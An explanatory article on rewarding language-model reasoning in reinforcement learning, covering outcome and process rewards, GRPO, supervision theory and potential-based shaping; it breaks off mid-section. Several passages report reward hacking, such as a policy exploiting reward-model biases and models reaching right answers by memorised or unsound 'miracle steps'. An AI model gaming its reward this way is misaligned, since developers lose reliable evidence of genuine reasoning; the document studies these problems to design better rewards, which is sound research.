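# Rewarding the reasoning of language models in reinforcement learning, with one reward model or several

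## How reinforcement learning rewards a language model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. In the trace, it sets up the problem, calculates, and sometimes rechecks a step. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that text like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. The score, called the reward, can depend on the final answer, the reasoning trace, or both.

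Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it works as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) state that the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the tokens of a response. This goal favors sound reasoning only if the reward measures it or if sound reasoning helps the policy earn a reward for something else.

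### One training step

Suppose the prompt is this school problem: "Mia has 4 bags of 13 marbles and gives 7 marbles away. How many does she keep?" The answer is 45. The policy writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, each with its own reasoning trace and answer. The rollouts differ because the policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Each rollout receives a score. The algorithm compares the scores and updates the policy's weights to make the text in the better rollouts more probable and the text in the worse ones less probable. The next step starts from the updated policy and fresh prompts.

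*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large-scale run that trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of the run's 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts in total. The prompt instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, so a program could find the answer without using the reasoning. The program compared mathematics answers with a reference answer and ran code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, was for using the markers correctly, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

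### Three ways to score one solution

Now suppose one of the rollouts for the marble problem reads as follows.

1. Mia starts with 4 × 13 marbles and gives away 7.
2. 4 × 13 = 53.
3. 53 − 7 = 45.

Answer: 45.

Line 2 is one too high, since 4 × 13 is 52. Line 3 is one too low, since 53 − 7 is 46. The errors cancel, so the answer is right.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. Where a reference answer exists, the reward can come from a verifier, which is a program or rule that checks whether the final answer is correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the marble solution receives the same reward of 1 as a flawless solution.

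Many tasks have no reference answer, so developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to score text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says that developers began to use reward models widely around 2022 to fit language models to human preferences. A reward model can also learn from examples labelled by a verifier to predict whether a whole solution is correct, but it then tends to miss the same errors as the verifier. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that automatic grading marks a solution as correct when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer, and cites earlier work in which models trained on outcomes regularly reached right answers this way.

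A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the trace, and developers train it on labels for individual steps. A good PRM would give line 1 a high score and lines 2 and 3 low ones. Lightman and colleagues treat each score as the probability that the step is correct, then multiply these probabilities to get a single score for the solution. If the three lines scored 0.98, 0.05 and 0.10 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.005.

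A thinking reward is a single score for the quality of a whole reasoning trace, given by a model that reads all of it. For the marble solution, the score might be 0.2 out of 1, with some credit for the correct plan and none for the arithmetic. A single score can't show where the mistake is, but it can reflect qualities of the trace as a whole, such as whether it includes a check of the result.

So the same text receives a reward of 1, 0.005 or 0.2. The placement of the rewards also differs, because an outcome reward comes entirely at the last token, whereas a PRM can give a reward at the end of each step. Liu and colleagues stress this difference because it affects credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long text deserve the reward.

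### From scores to an update

The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout or step did than a baseline, and it sets the direction and size of the update. The comparison is needed because a reward of 1 may be normal on an easy prompt, where every rollout can earn it, but rare on a hard one.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a separate model that learns to predict future reward. That model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares several rollouts of the same prompt with one another. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

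$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each reward is one standard deviation above or below the mean, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The exact values depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes: software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gets advantages of about ±0.87, with the same signs.

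With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a rollout that rollout's advantage. If the marble solution is the first of the four, the update makes "4 × 13 = 53" more probable, with the same weight as the correct plan in line 1. This does less damage than it seems to, because most rollouts with false arithmetic end in wrong answers, so over many prompts training penalizes false arithmetic far more often than it rewards it. An outcome reward relies on that average and can't correct individual cases.

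*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for PRMs. It normalises the step scores across the whole group in the same way, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. In the marble solution, the tokens of line 2 would get the sum for lines 2 and 3. The tokens of line 1 would get the sum for all three lines, so the low scores of lines 2 and 3 would reduce their total even though line 1 is correct.

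When all the rewards in a group are equal, as in 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small positive constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. In the group with four correct solutions, one might be careful and another might be the marble solution with its two mistakes. An outcome reward cannot distinguish them, but a reward for reasoning could, which is one of the practical attractions of rewarding reasoning.

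Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in reward when the standard deviation is small, as it is on prompts where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias and reports a proposal to drop the division. But dropping it gives less weight to rare successes on hard prompts, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

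GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a set range. It also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. Neither method tests whether the reward encourages the right behavior.

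### Reward hacking

A reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It can happen without any intent by the policy. If a reward model overrates some kind of response, rollouts of that kind get positive advantages, and the update makes them more common in the next batch.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that when a policy was trained against a reward model for helpfulness, its reward kept rising while its results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using an earlier DeepSeek model to judge which response in each pair was better. DeepSeek's explanation is that the policy had learned to exploit biases in the reward model. The results fit that explanation but do not identify the biases, and a policy could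 also lose programming skill simply because the training rewarded something else. Acting on its explanation, DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. For reasoning tasks, it used no trained reward models in reinforcement learning, whether to score outcomes or individual reasoning steps.

### Training with scores and selecting with them

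Reward models can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, a reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. People often cite success at best-of-N selection as evidence that the same scores would make a good training reward.

The best-known result for process rewards comes from using a process reward model (PRM) to select solutions. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had a generator based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Of the solutions their PRM chose, 78.2% had the right answer. Liu and colleagues compare this with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment where both learned from the same data. Its advantage grew with the number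 of solutions to choose from. Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve the generator with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), gives a different impression. It opens by saying that OpenAI trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and adds that the method directly trains the model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Further down, it explains that in the actual measurement, reward models picked among finished solutions. A reader who stops after the first paragraph will think that OpenAI trained a policy on step rewards and saw it improve.

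Selection doesn't change the policy, so if the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad solution, the harm is limited to cases where such a solution is among the N. Training can make such solutions more common, because over thousands of updates the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including text unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. Selection also requires only that the top-scoring solution be good, whereas GRPO uses the score of every rollout in the group, so mistakes further down the ranking also affect the update.

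Experiments with reward models for general tasks support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set was more closely related to its results in best-of-N selection than in PPO training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model must find the correct response among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 candidate responses.

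They then used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training. Decent and good reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised that average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. These were built on a different base model from the policy's, or were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. A reward model that is excellent for selecting responses can therefore still be poor for training a policy.

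Those 17 reward models scored whole responses, and the training runs all began from one policy, so the experiment does not establish that step scores fail in training. It does show that a reward model that is good at selecting responses cannot be assumed to be good for training. PRMs therefore have to be judged by runs that train a policy on their scores. Based on such runs, Liu and colleagues conclude that the need for PRMs in reinforcement learning "remains under debate".

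The debate over rewarding reasoning raises two questions about the reward itself. The first is whether the reward is valid, meaning that maximising it still serves the original goal rather than a new one, such as writing traces that score well. The second is whether the reward is needed, since verifying the final answer takes little compute and may produce good reasoning as a by-product. A separate question is whether several reward models work better than one, which depends heavily on what the extra models do. They may measure different qualities, such as correctness and clarity, in which case someone has to decide how much each should count. Or they may form an ensemble, a set of models that score the same quality and whose scores the developer combines, in the hope that they do not all make the same mistakes.

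## Whether rewarding only the final answer is enough

The claim that a reward for reasoning is necessary can mean that a policy needs it to learn at all, to learn efficiently, or to reason soundly as well as answer correctly. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became good at mathematics and code with rewards that didn't depend on the content of its reasoning, which is strong evidence that a policy can learn without such a reward. But R1-Zero started from a large language model that could already solve some of the problems.

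Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, use a simple model to show why the initial policy matters. Their agent can take "thought actions", which earn no reward and change only the agent's internal thought state. They prove that an optimal policy never takes one, because thinking only delays the reward. Reinforcement learning can still teach the agent to think during training, but only if the current policy acts better after a thought than before it. In their example, an agent has to walk right along a row of ten cells, and its initial policy walks left in one thought state and right in the other. Training first teaches it to switch to the second thought state and then walk right, and only later to walk right without thinking.

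On this account, an outcome reward selects among behaviors the policy already has. A language model learns many of these from human text. On tasks where none of them ever succeeds, an outcome reward has nothing to reinforce.

### Three arguments for rewarding the reasoning

The most common argument against rewarding only the final answer is that it makes training inefficient, because one score must guide thousands of tokens. Suppose a mistake near the start ruins a rollout of 5,000 tokens. With an outcome reward, GRPO penalizes the sensible tokens as much as the mistake, and it takes many attempts for the misplaced penalties to average out. A score for each step could identify the mistake in a single rollout.

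Another argument concerns groups of rollouts that are all right or all wrong, where outcome rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, then *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group of G rollouts as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt, so it gets no signal from the reward when all of them are right or all are wrong. If each rollout is right with probability p, the chance of this with 16 rollouts, as in the R1-Zero run, is about 0.003% when p is 0.5, 19% when p is 0.9, and 85% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Prompts that the policy has nearly mastered, or can hardly ever solve, therefore use a lot of compute for little learning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that performance was lower where more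 problems had only wrong rollouts (a correlation of −0.86). This is weak evidence that such problems harm training, since a worse policy will fail more problems whatever the cause.

Developers can reduce the waste without rewarding reasoning by choosing prompts of medium difficulty. But step scores can create a signal on problems that the policy never solves, which choosing prompts cannot do. *TRCA* (2026), which describes a training method for agents that act over many steps, uses step scores as the main way to tell rollouts apart in groups where every rollout fails.

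Step scores or a thinking reward risk training the model on noise. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of prompts on which a reward varies within the group, and a finely graded reward will vary on almost all of them. Some of that variation is noise, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation. If four correct rollouts receive thinking rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91, their advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, which are as large as in a group with two right and two wrong answers.

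The last argument is that outcome rewards reinforce bad reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer. Averaging over many prompts limits the damage from slips like those in the marble problem, but not from bad reasoning that reliably reaches right answers. A policy that has memorized the answer to a well-known problem, and writes a few plausible lines before it, gets the full reward every time, and more training strengthens the habit. Extra rollouts do not fix this, because the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

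### How often right answers rest on bad reasoning

Estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning depend on the model, the problems and the strictness of the judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined 2,000 samples from Alibaba's small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. Anthropic's model Claude judged the reasoning, so the figure includes Claude's mistakes.

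Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people inspect solutions with correct final answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. They sorted the flaws into six kinds. The most common kind, applying a rule without checking its conditions, was fairly mild. An example is dividing by x without ruling out that x is zero. Others were worse, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. In what the paper calls a miracle step, the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. A single percentage for "flawed reasoning" can therefore combine missing checks with solutions that contain no real derivation.

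To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its top 64 candidate answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model had memorized the answers, though it is only a correlation.

They also tested larger models on 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers had rested on flawed reasoning. Reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions were prone to unsound solutions, so these rates don't apply to ordinary problems, and all four models date from 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of about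 16 percentage points between correct answers and correct reasoning, and finds that the gap is smaller in the best and largest models.

The evidence is mixed on whether training with outcome rewards makes reasoning worse. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) followed a model that reasons about images as well as text. The model's accuracy rose from 51% to 54% during training, but the share of rollouts whose reasoning did not match their answer also rose, from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

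*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found declines on some tasks but gains on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On those problems, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, a measure of how much the reasoning affects the answer rose from 0.23 to 0.51, and a measure of the reasoning's verifiability rose from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper's explanation is that outcome rewards improve reasoning when the policy cannot succeed without it.

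Results can also differ between problems in the same run. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that on some hard problems, the reasoning in the policy's correct rollouts stayed poor throughout training, as scored by GPT-5-mini.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when an outcome reward is enough to produce attention to the steps. It concerns a model that reads a solution, writes out its thoughts and then predicts whether the solution succeeds, with a reward only for the prediction. The paper proves that the thoughts must contain information about the correctness of the steps under three conditions:

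- The model cannot guess the outcome directly from the solution.
- Training actually makes the predictions accurate.
- The correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome.

The theorem is about judging solutions, but its conditions also help explain the results for policies that write them. A policy that has memorized an answer can skip the reasoning, and in the marble problem two wrong steps still led to the right answer.

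Mang and colleagues tested the remedy by training the same small model twice with the same settings, once with an outcome reward and once with a reward model that scored the whole solution against a list of criteria for that problem. They then measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem from AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, had both a right answer and sound reasoning. This rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the reward model, and miracle steps fell by 71%.

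One reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, scored the examples that trained the reward model, and judged the final results. According to human checks, Gemini did not favor the policy trained on its criteria. But that policy, unlike the one trained with the outcome reward, still learned indirectly from the judgments of a much stronger model.

### How much more data outcome rewards need

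*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two ways of learning from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. Under process supervision, the learner sees a reward for every step, while under outcome supervision it sees only the total for each attempt. The main theorem is that, given good enough data, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

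The proof works by recovering the missing step rewards. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, each of which assigns a reward to every possible step. It picks the function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, then uses that function to fill in the gaps. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can now run on the completed data. For any policy π, the error in its estimated total reward satisfies

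$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, and the other J is its expected total under the recovered rewards. H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate functions, and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

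C measures how well the data covers the policy π. It is the largest ratio, over every step in every situation, of how often π takes the step to how often the policy that produced the data does. If π takes some step ten times as often as the data policy, C is at least 10. If π takes a step that the data policy never takes, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Researchers had expected outcome supervision to require data that covers whole attempts, which is far more demanding than covering single steps. If π is twice as likely as the data policy to take each step of a 20-step solution, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole solution. The ratio for single steps can stay much smaller if many different paths lead to the same situation.

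This condition is hard to meet with language models. If the situation is the entire text so far, only one path leads to it, so the ratio for the last step equals the ratio for the whole attempt. The theorem still holds, but C can grow exponentially with the length of the trace. The result is reassuring only to the extent that differently worded texts with the same content count as one situation.

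The theorem also assumes that the candidate functions include the true one. To guarantee a good final policy, the simple version needs data that covers every policy the algorithm might produce, since the recovered rewards could be wrong where data is sparse. Finally, the outcome reward must be the sum of the step rewards, so that both kinds of supervision serve the same goal. In the marble problem they do not, because the outcome reward is 1 and a good PRM gives two of the three steps low scores. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to learn to get right answers, not whether the reasoning is sound.

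Even a polynomial factor can mean that many more attempts are needed. The error bound grows with H to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of N, so keeping it constant requires N to grow with the cube of H. Going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the required number of attempts by 125, even if coverage stays equally good. Because this is an upper bound on the error, the real requirement may be lower.

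Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to a learner that collects its own data, as a policy does in training. With good coverage, outcome rewards again come close to step rewards, within roughly a factor of H. But they construct a family of two-step problems where, if the reward function has d dimensions, the number of attempts needed grows with d² under step rewards and exponentially with d under outcome rewards.

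Step rewards let the learner use the known mathematical form of the reward, which is obscured when the learner receives only the sum of two rewards. The two results are compatible because the one favorable to outcome rewards depends on coverage, which can be very poor in problems like these. The example also shows that outcome rewards can make learning harder even when there are very few steps.

Two works from 2026 find that the advantage of step labels over final answers grows with the length of the reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, studies how many examples it takes to learn a verifier that reads a chain of n steps and decides whether it reaches the right answer. Guo finds that learning from final answers takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. Guo's explanation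 is that a wrong final answer does not show which step failed, so the learner has to search for it. The gap exists only if different ways of reasoning can produce the same distribution of final answers. Otherwise, step labels add almost nothing.

Guo notes that this is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. The theorem holds "up to polynomial factors", which allows a factor of n/ln n because it is smaller than n. Learning a verifier is also a different task from learning a policy.

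The figures of 6.7 and 21.7 are predictions. For MATH solutions, which average 14.3 steps, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or about 4.1 after allowing for wrong labels. Guo measured 4.8. The proof is harder to assess, because Guo's theorem bounds the error for both step labels and outcome labels in proportion to n, so the ratio of the two bounds is only a ratio of logarithms. The factor n/ln n has to come from the separate argument about searching for the failed step.

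The ratio also counts examples, not labels. A 20-step example needs 20 step labels but only one outcome label, so with 6.7 times fewer examples, process supervision still needs about three times as many labels. It saves money when attempts are expensive and labels are cheap, as when a program does the labelling, but it may cost more when human experts label the steps.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a more severe limit. In Emadi's model, good and bad early steps can lead to similar later situations, so evidence about an early step fades by a factor η with each step that follows. With N attempts and an initial signal of strength Δ², final outcomes are informative only about steps within roughly this distance of the end:

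$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(N\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

For η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 attempts, the limit is about 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would add only about 14 steps. Rollouts from the same starting point help less than independent ones because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation between any two rollouts is 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

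Emadi explains that this setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps. The works therefore do not contradict each other. The practical question is how good coverage is for real language models with long traces.

The fading may do little harm to accuracy. If the final outcome is nearly the same after a good early step as after a bad one, the bad step barely lowers the policy's success rate. An outcome reward may then leave many early mistakes uncorrected, which still matters to someone who wants sound reasoning.

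*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, a learner that sees complete reasoning chains does not need more examples as the chains get longer. This supports the intuition that intermediate steps are valuable, but the theorem does not carry over to PRMs, because a worked solution contains the right continuation at every point, while a step score only rates what the policy has written.

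### An experiment with exact checks

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built a task in which a program can check every step. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs of quantities, where each quantity is calculated from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The program turns each graph into a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival. One problem describes the schools in three cities, and the model has to work out how many public high schools one of them has.

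The models had 100 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2–10 operations. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems with 11–14 operations. The hardest test problems had 15–20 operations, and the models solved almost none of these before reinforcement learning.

The program checks a solution by comparing it with the original graph. A step is correct only if it defines the right quantity, uses the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. The process score is the share of the graph's quantities that the solution gets right. Zhang and colleagues compared an outcome reward with several mixtures of outcome and process scores, and with a strict rule that gave the outcome reward only if every step was correct. For example, a solution with the right answer but only three-quarters of its steps correct gets 1 under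 the outcome reward and 0 under the strict rule. Under a mixture of 0.2 outcome and 0.8 process, it gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

Including the process score raised the single-attempt success rate by 4–5% on problems with 15–20 operations. The mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning, and the strict rule also brought substantial gains.

The strict rule rewards fewer rollouts than an outcome reward does, and it also gives only a single number for the whole rollout. Its gains therefore can't come from richer feedback or better credit assignment. They probably come from no longer rewarding right answers with wrong steps, which supports the argument about soundness more than the arguments about efficiency.

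Zhang and colleagues' measure of success supports the same conclusion. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer and every step were correct, so the process rewards trained the policies on what the test measured. The 4–5% gain is in fully correct solutions and does not show that the policies reached more right answers.

The choice of training problems also had a large effect. Reward stopped rising when reinforcement learning used problems with 7–10 operations, which the model had largely mastered, or 17–20, which were too hard for it. One would expect this if most groups of answers to the same problem were all right or all wrong. A developer could try problems of more suitable difficulty before adding step scores.

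*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also found that mixing process and outcome rewards helped small models solving mathematics problems. Of the rewards compared, a mixture of 0.9 process and 0.1 outcome produced the largest share of logically valid traces, 60%. With process rewards alone, solutions differed from the reference by 6.49 steps, compared with 3.64 with outcome rewards alone. The paper attributes the larger difference to a tendency towards wordy reasoning.

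The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is easier to interpret than one with a trained PRM because a program compares solutions with a known graph. If training on a PRM's scores fails, step information may be of little use, the PRM may have scored the steps badly, or the policy may have learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes. The program largely removes the last two explanations, although a valid solution that takes a different route through the problem loses credit. Still, the gain of 4–5% is a fair estimate of how much nearly error-free step information helps a very small model on this artificial task. Most real problems come with no such graph, so developers need a trained model to score the steps, and its errors can reduce that gain.

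## When a reward for reasoning leaves the goal unchanged

A trained reward model will misjudge some steps, so a developer who adds its scores to an outcome reward needs to know whether they can change what the policy ultimately learns to do. Reward shaping is the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning of an existing goal. An added reward is valid if the same policies are best with it as without it, even if it slows learning.

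Bonuses that look sensible often fail this test. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen simplifies the problem to a short row of positions, where each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so a rider that keeps going back and forth can eventually collect more than one that reaches the goal.

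### Bonuses that cancel out

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They attach a number, called the potential, to every state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus all the text written so far. The bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

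$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 from each position to the next and γ is 1, a move forward adds 3 to the reward and a move back subtracts 3, so riding back and forth adds no net bonus.

Over a solution of N steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

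The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the policy enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the developer sets the potential of every finished solution to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on the prompt, so every solution to the same prompt loses the same amount of reward, and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

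The table shows a four-step solution. The potential is an estimate of the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, and γ is 1.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the problem | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 2. Makes a slip | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3. Finds and corrects the slip | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
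| 4. Gives the right answer | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Whole solution | | | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

A solution without the slip might pass through potentials of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and it would also total 0.5. Any solution with a wrong answer totals −0.5. A policy's average total on this prompt is therefore its accuracy minus 0.5, whatever potentials its solutions pass through.

The estimates don't have to be right for the guarantee to hold. Suppose the reward model reverses them, putting the potential at 0.9 after the slip and 0.1 after the correction. The four bonuses become +0.1, +0.3, −0.8 and −0.1, which still add up to −0.5. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds, citing earlier work, that the guarantee survives even if the potential changes during training, so a developer can keep improving the reward model. However, the theorem guarantees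 only that the best policy stays the same, not that training will find it. Wrong potentials can encourage bad steps for a while, and a training run of limited length may end before the policy recovers.

Wiewiora (2011) makes the same distinction in another way. For algorithms that store an estimate of the future reward for each action, Wiewiora proves that shaping with a potential produces the same updates as starting from different initial estimates, so the potential works like a hint given before learning starts.

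The potential must be zero at the end of every episode, or shaping can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ equal to 1 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the best policy now chooses the ending with no original reward. This happens because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on the final state, s_N. The problem is easy to miss in a task with a single goal, since every successful attempt ends at the same potential. But a language model can finish a solution in countless ways, and each is a separate ending that can have a different potential.

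In the outcome version of GRPO, shaping lowers every total reward in a group by the same Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group mean cancels this shift, so the advantages do not change. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns different credit to different steps.

The version of GRPO for PRMs does that, but it normalizes the step scores first, which breaks the cancellation. The bonuses in the table average −0.125 per step. If that were the group's average, subtracting it would add 0.125 to every step, and an eight-step solution would gain 0.5 more than a four-step one. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards the change a tool call makes in whether the model can answer correctly. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but because of GRPO's normalization, the paper calls the theory "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

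Other recent methods borrow the idea just as loosely. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses an ideal potential, which rises along the error-free part of a proof and collapses at the first error, as a guide to good step rewards. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount factor depend on length to discourage long-winded reasoning. Unless the outcome reward has the same discount, the potentials no longer cancel completely, and the remainder penalizes length, which may be useful but changes the goal.

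### What happens with raw step scores

A simpler approach is to add the step scores themselves. In the four-step solution, the scores after the first three steps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, so the total is 2.7 with the outcome reward of 1. A solution that restates the problem ten times, scores 0.6 each time and then gives a wrong answer gets a total of 6. This is equivalent to riding in circles, because nothing subtracts the score for a promising state when the policy moves on.

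*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses of this kind favor longer attempts, and that one-time bonuses can still change which attempts are preferred. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and checking the result earns a one-time bonus of 0.3. A policy that always checks and is right 80% of the time averages 1.1, while one that never checks and is right 90% of the time averages 0.9.

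Developers can test a bonus by adding it up over each complete solution. If the sum is the same for every possible solution to a prompt, the bonus does not change the ranking of policies. *Calculus on MDPs* explains how far the theory extends beyond this case.

Ng and colleagues showed that potential differences are the only added rewards that keep the best policy unchanged under all possible rules for how actions lead to new states. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that they remain the only ones even if the best policy must stay unchanged under only a much smaller set of possible rules. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, for instance because they are tiny, but the developer has to show this case by case. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that anyone who shapes rewards with a language model either use the potential form or justify not using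 it.

### Advantages as step rewards

The potential in the table was a chance of success, which raises the question of whose chance it is. Let μ be any fixed policy. Write V^μ(s) for the chance that μ reaches the right answer from state s, and Q^μ(s, a) for its chance once it has taken step a. The advantage of the step under μ is the difference:

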